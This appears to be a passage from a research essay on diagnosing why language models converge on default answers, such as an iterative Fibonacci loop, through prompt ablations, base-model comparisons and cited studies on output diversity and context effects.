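One can find the cause of a particular default by changing one part of the request at a time, collecting new replies and counting the answers again. Anyone can do the first five checks below, but the last two require an open model.

| Check | If the default persists | If it weakens or changes |
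|---|---|---|
| Remove the instruction | The convergence doesn't need the instruction | The instruction contributes to it |
| Paraphrase the instruction | Its exact wording matters little | Particular words matter |
| Replace it with its opposite | Its meaning has little effect on this choice | Its meaning affects the choice |
| Reorder the problem | This order doesn't decide the answer | The model's answer depends on presentation |
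| Point to an alternative | The model can't produce it, or the hint was too weak | The model can produce it but rarely chooses it |
| Try the base model | The preference existed before post-training | Post-training or the new prompt format matters |
| Compare training stages | The later stage added little | The later stage changed the preference |

The checks need more replies than most people would collect. Narula and colleagues calculate that 35 runs per cue give only a 25–39% chance of detecting a 15-point shift. About 80 valid replies per version give a four-in-five chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 60%. It's also best to decide in advance how small a change must be to count as no change, as Hou and Tang did when they tested whether shuffling a puzzle affected validity.

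Removing an instruction can make more answers valid. If a prompt no longer requires constant memory, the loop's share of answers may fall simply because other programs are now allowed. One can correct for this by comparing the relative shares of only the answers that are valid under both versions of the prompt.

Paraphrases have to change only the wording of a prompt. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) requires versions of a prompt to share the task, any inserted content, the answer format and the level of reasoning. A paraphrase that also asks for a short answer tests two changes at once. Using several paraphrases helps, because a single one might contain a word that influences the answers. The pooled variety of the answers can be split in the same way as before, and *Diversifying Long Prompt Image Generation through Structured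 Prompt Embedding Space Sampling* (2025) derives the formula for this split for reworded image prompts.

The base-model check is harder to interpret because a base model may not follow a request. Fortier and colleagues left base models out of their comparison of training stages for this reason. In separate tests, they found that a friendly opening was enough to make base models converge, so the prompt used in place of a request can itself create a default. A fairer comparison would give several text-completion prompts to both the base model and the finished one.

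Even if a base model has the same default, it may give that answer more often than the answer appears in its training text. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (Wu and Farnia, 2026) compared OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo with their public training data. Each model was given the first three to five tokens of a passage, and the study examined the next two to four. With ordinary sampling, the effective number of continuations was 8–12% lower than in the data (297 against 339 for OLMo). Cao and colleagues found the opposite over longer passages, where errors accumulate. Neither result shows whether a base model produces one complete program or design more often than it appears in the training text.

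The system prompt, chat template and sampling settings should stay the same across the training stages being compared. Hou and Tang's comparison before and after DPO didn't meet this condition.

A training stage can also make models agree more with each other, which a test of one model won't detect. Qiu and colleagues found that the embedding distance between OLMo 3's and Tülu 3's answers fell from 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning to 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR. This suggests that preference tuning made the two models' answers more similar. But both models come from the Allen Institute for AI, so the result may not apply to models from different companies.

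### Applying the checks to a Fibonacci request

Suppose a coding assistant runs on Claude Sonnet 4, and its system prompt contains the junior-developer role. Whenever a user asks for a Fibonacci function, the assistant writes the loop. Narula and colleagues' results cover several of the checks. The numbers marked illustrative below are invented.

Without the role, this model still wrote the loop in all 20 runs, so the role is not needed for the convergence. The role matters more for some other models, which often used different algorithms without it.

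Since the default persists without the role, the next step is to paraphrase the request itself. If five versions produced the loop in 97 of 100 replies (an illustrative figure), the default would not depend on one particular wording.

Either a senior engineer or a computer science professor could serve as the opposite of the junior role. Across all configurations, models used the loop 91% of the time as a senior engineer but only 14% of the time as a professor, so seniority is probably not what matters. The junior role included a preference for simple approaches, while the professor role included a preference for algorithms with proven bounds. Claude switched completely to matrix exponentiation as a professor, which shows that its preference for the loop depends on the context.

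Such a short request has little to reorder. If the example were moved before the function's name, the loop might still appear in 98 of 100 replies (an illustrative figure), but this wouldn't rule out a hidden order in which the model considers algorithms. Listing the five algorithms in different orders would better test whether presentation matters, but it would also give the model options that the original request didn't mention.

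Pointing a model to an alternative should get it to change its answer. Models nearly always used an algorithm when Narula and colleagues named it, and Claude wrote matrix exponentiation correctly in the role of a professor.

Anthropic doesn't publish Claude's base model or intermediate versions, so the last two checks need an open model with the same default. Suppose its base version completes a file with the loop 55% of the time, rising to 78% after supervised fine-tuning, 86% after DPO and 87% after RLVR (all illustrative). Pretraining would then have made the loop the most common choice, and supervised fine-tuning would have caused most of the later increase. Claude's default might have developed differently.

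Claude therefore most likely gives this algorithm because of a preference it learned in training, which the role supports but doesn't create. Deleting the role won't get this user a different algorithm, but asking for one by name probably will.

### Does neutral context narrow answers or widen them?

Two studies seem to conflict on the effect of context that is irrelevant to the task. Narula and colleagues found that random identifiers made the Fibonacci loop more common. But in the gallery tests, removing part of the prompt made Canvas 2D more common, and Model Theory concluded that less context means more convergence.

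However, the text that Model Theory removed was not neutral, because it told the models that they had creative freedom and described the gallery. Removing it also didn't reduce variety in every respect. Dark backgrounds became less common, and the entropy of page titles hardly changed for Claude and Gemini, though it fell from 0.96 to 0.89 for GPT.

The identifiers probably narrowed the answers mainly by making different models give the same answer. In the repeated runs, Claude and GPT-4o used the loop every time even without a cue, so most of the increase must have come from other models. The two studies therefore changed different kinds of text and measured different kinds of convergence.

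Giving agents an unrelated document can also widen their discussion of a design. In *When Context Hurts*, Vigraham (2026) gave ten software design tasks to teams of five Claude Sonnet 4 agents and measured how many known design trade-offs they discussed. For a rate limiter, teams without extra context discussed 3% of the trade-offs and built what Vigraham calls the standard solution. An unrelated technical document raised that share to 39%, but it made no statistically significant difference on the other nine tasks.

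Vigraham argues that context helps when a team would otherwise settle on a default and hurts when the team is already exploring. The evidence is a correlation of −0.82 between a task's score without context and the change that context produces. But this correlation depends heavily on one task, the rate limiter. For one kind of context, transcripts of another team's discussion, the correlation is −0.83 across all ten tasks and only −0.29 without the rate limiter. Some negative correlation would appear even if context had no effect, because a task whose first score is low by chance tends to score higher the next time. A team can also discuss several designs and still build the usual one.

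Vigraham also reports that added documents disrupted convergence caused by training, but not convergence caused by explicit instructions. If so, adding an unrelated document would be an easy extra check. But some of those instructions told the teams to follow a particular pattern, which makes other designs invalid, so the teams may simply have been obeying.

Answers can also vary more when each request contains different irrelevant text. Agrawal and Goyal (2026), in *Addressing LLM Diversity by Infusing Random Concepts*, sent requests such as "Name 10 Hollywood actors" 100 times, each time with a different random word in front. For the small model Gemma 3 4B, the entropy of the answers rose from 3.85 to 4.16 bits, like going from about 14 equally common items to 18. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it rose only from 3.65 to 3.69 bits.

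Because the words differed, some or all of this gain could be mutual information between the word and the answer. Each word might lead to a list as predictable as before. Agrawal and Goyal could test this by sending the same word many times. If the lists vary no more than they do without the word, a fixed word in a company's system prompt won't help, but a new word for each request will.

### Why the causes don't add up

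The checks can show that both training and an instruction contribute to a default, but they can't always say how much each contributes. Suppose an answer has these shares (illustrative):

| | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30% | 40% |
| Finished model | 40% | 90% |

Post-training and the instruction together add 60 points. The instruction adds 10 points to the base model's share but 50 to the finished model's. Post-training likewise adds 10 points without the instruction and 50 with it. Most of the increase appears only when both are present, so there is no single correct way to divide it between them.

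This kind of interaction is likely because an instruction acts through associations that the model learned in training. For example, a chat template's special markers have no ordinary meaning, and a model learns during fine-tuning that they precede an assistant's reply. Without that training, the markers would have little effect. Yun and colleagues found that the template lowers the entropy of the next token most noticeably early in a reply. They suggest that the markers make the model commit too soon to a familiar kind of answer.

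The same word can also have different associations in different models, as the professor role did for Claude and Gemini. When two cues conflict, the effect of each alone doesn't reliably predict their effect together. Narula and colleagues tested seven combinations in which a role and a stated priority favoured different algorithms. The most common algorithm was the one favoured by the priority in four combinations and by the role in only one.

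Researchers could test directly whether the role works through learned associations by fine-tuning two copies of an open model on the same programs, pairing the word "professor" with matrix exponentiation in one copy and with the loop in the other. If it does, the two copies should tend to produce different algorithms when given the same prompt.
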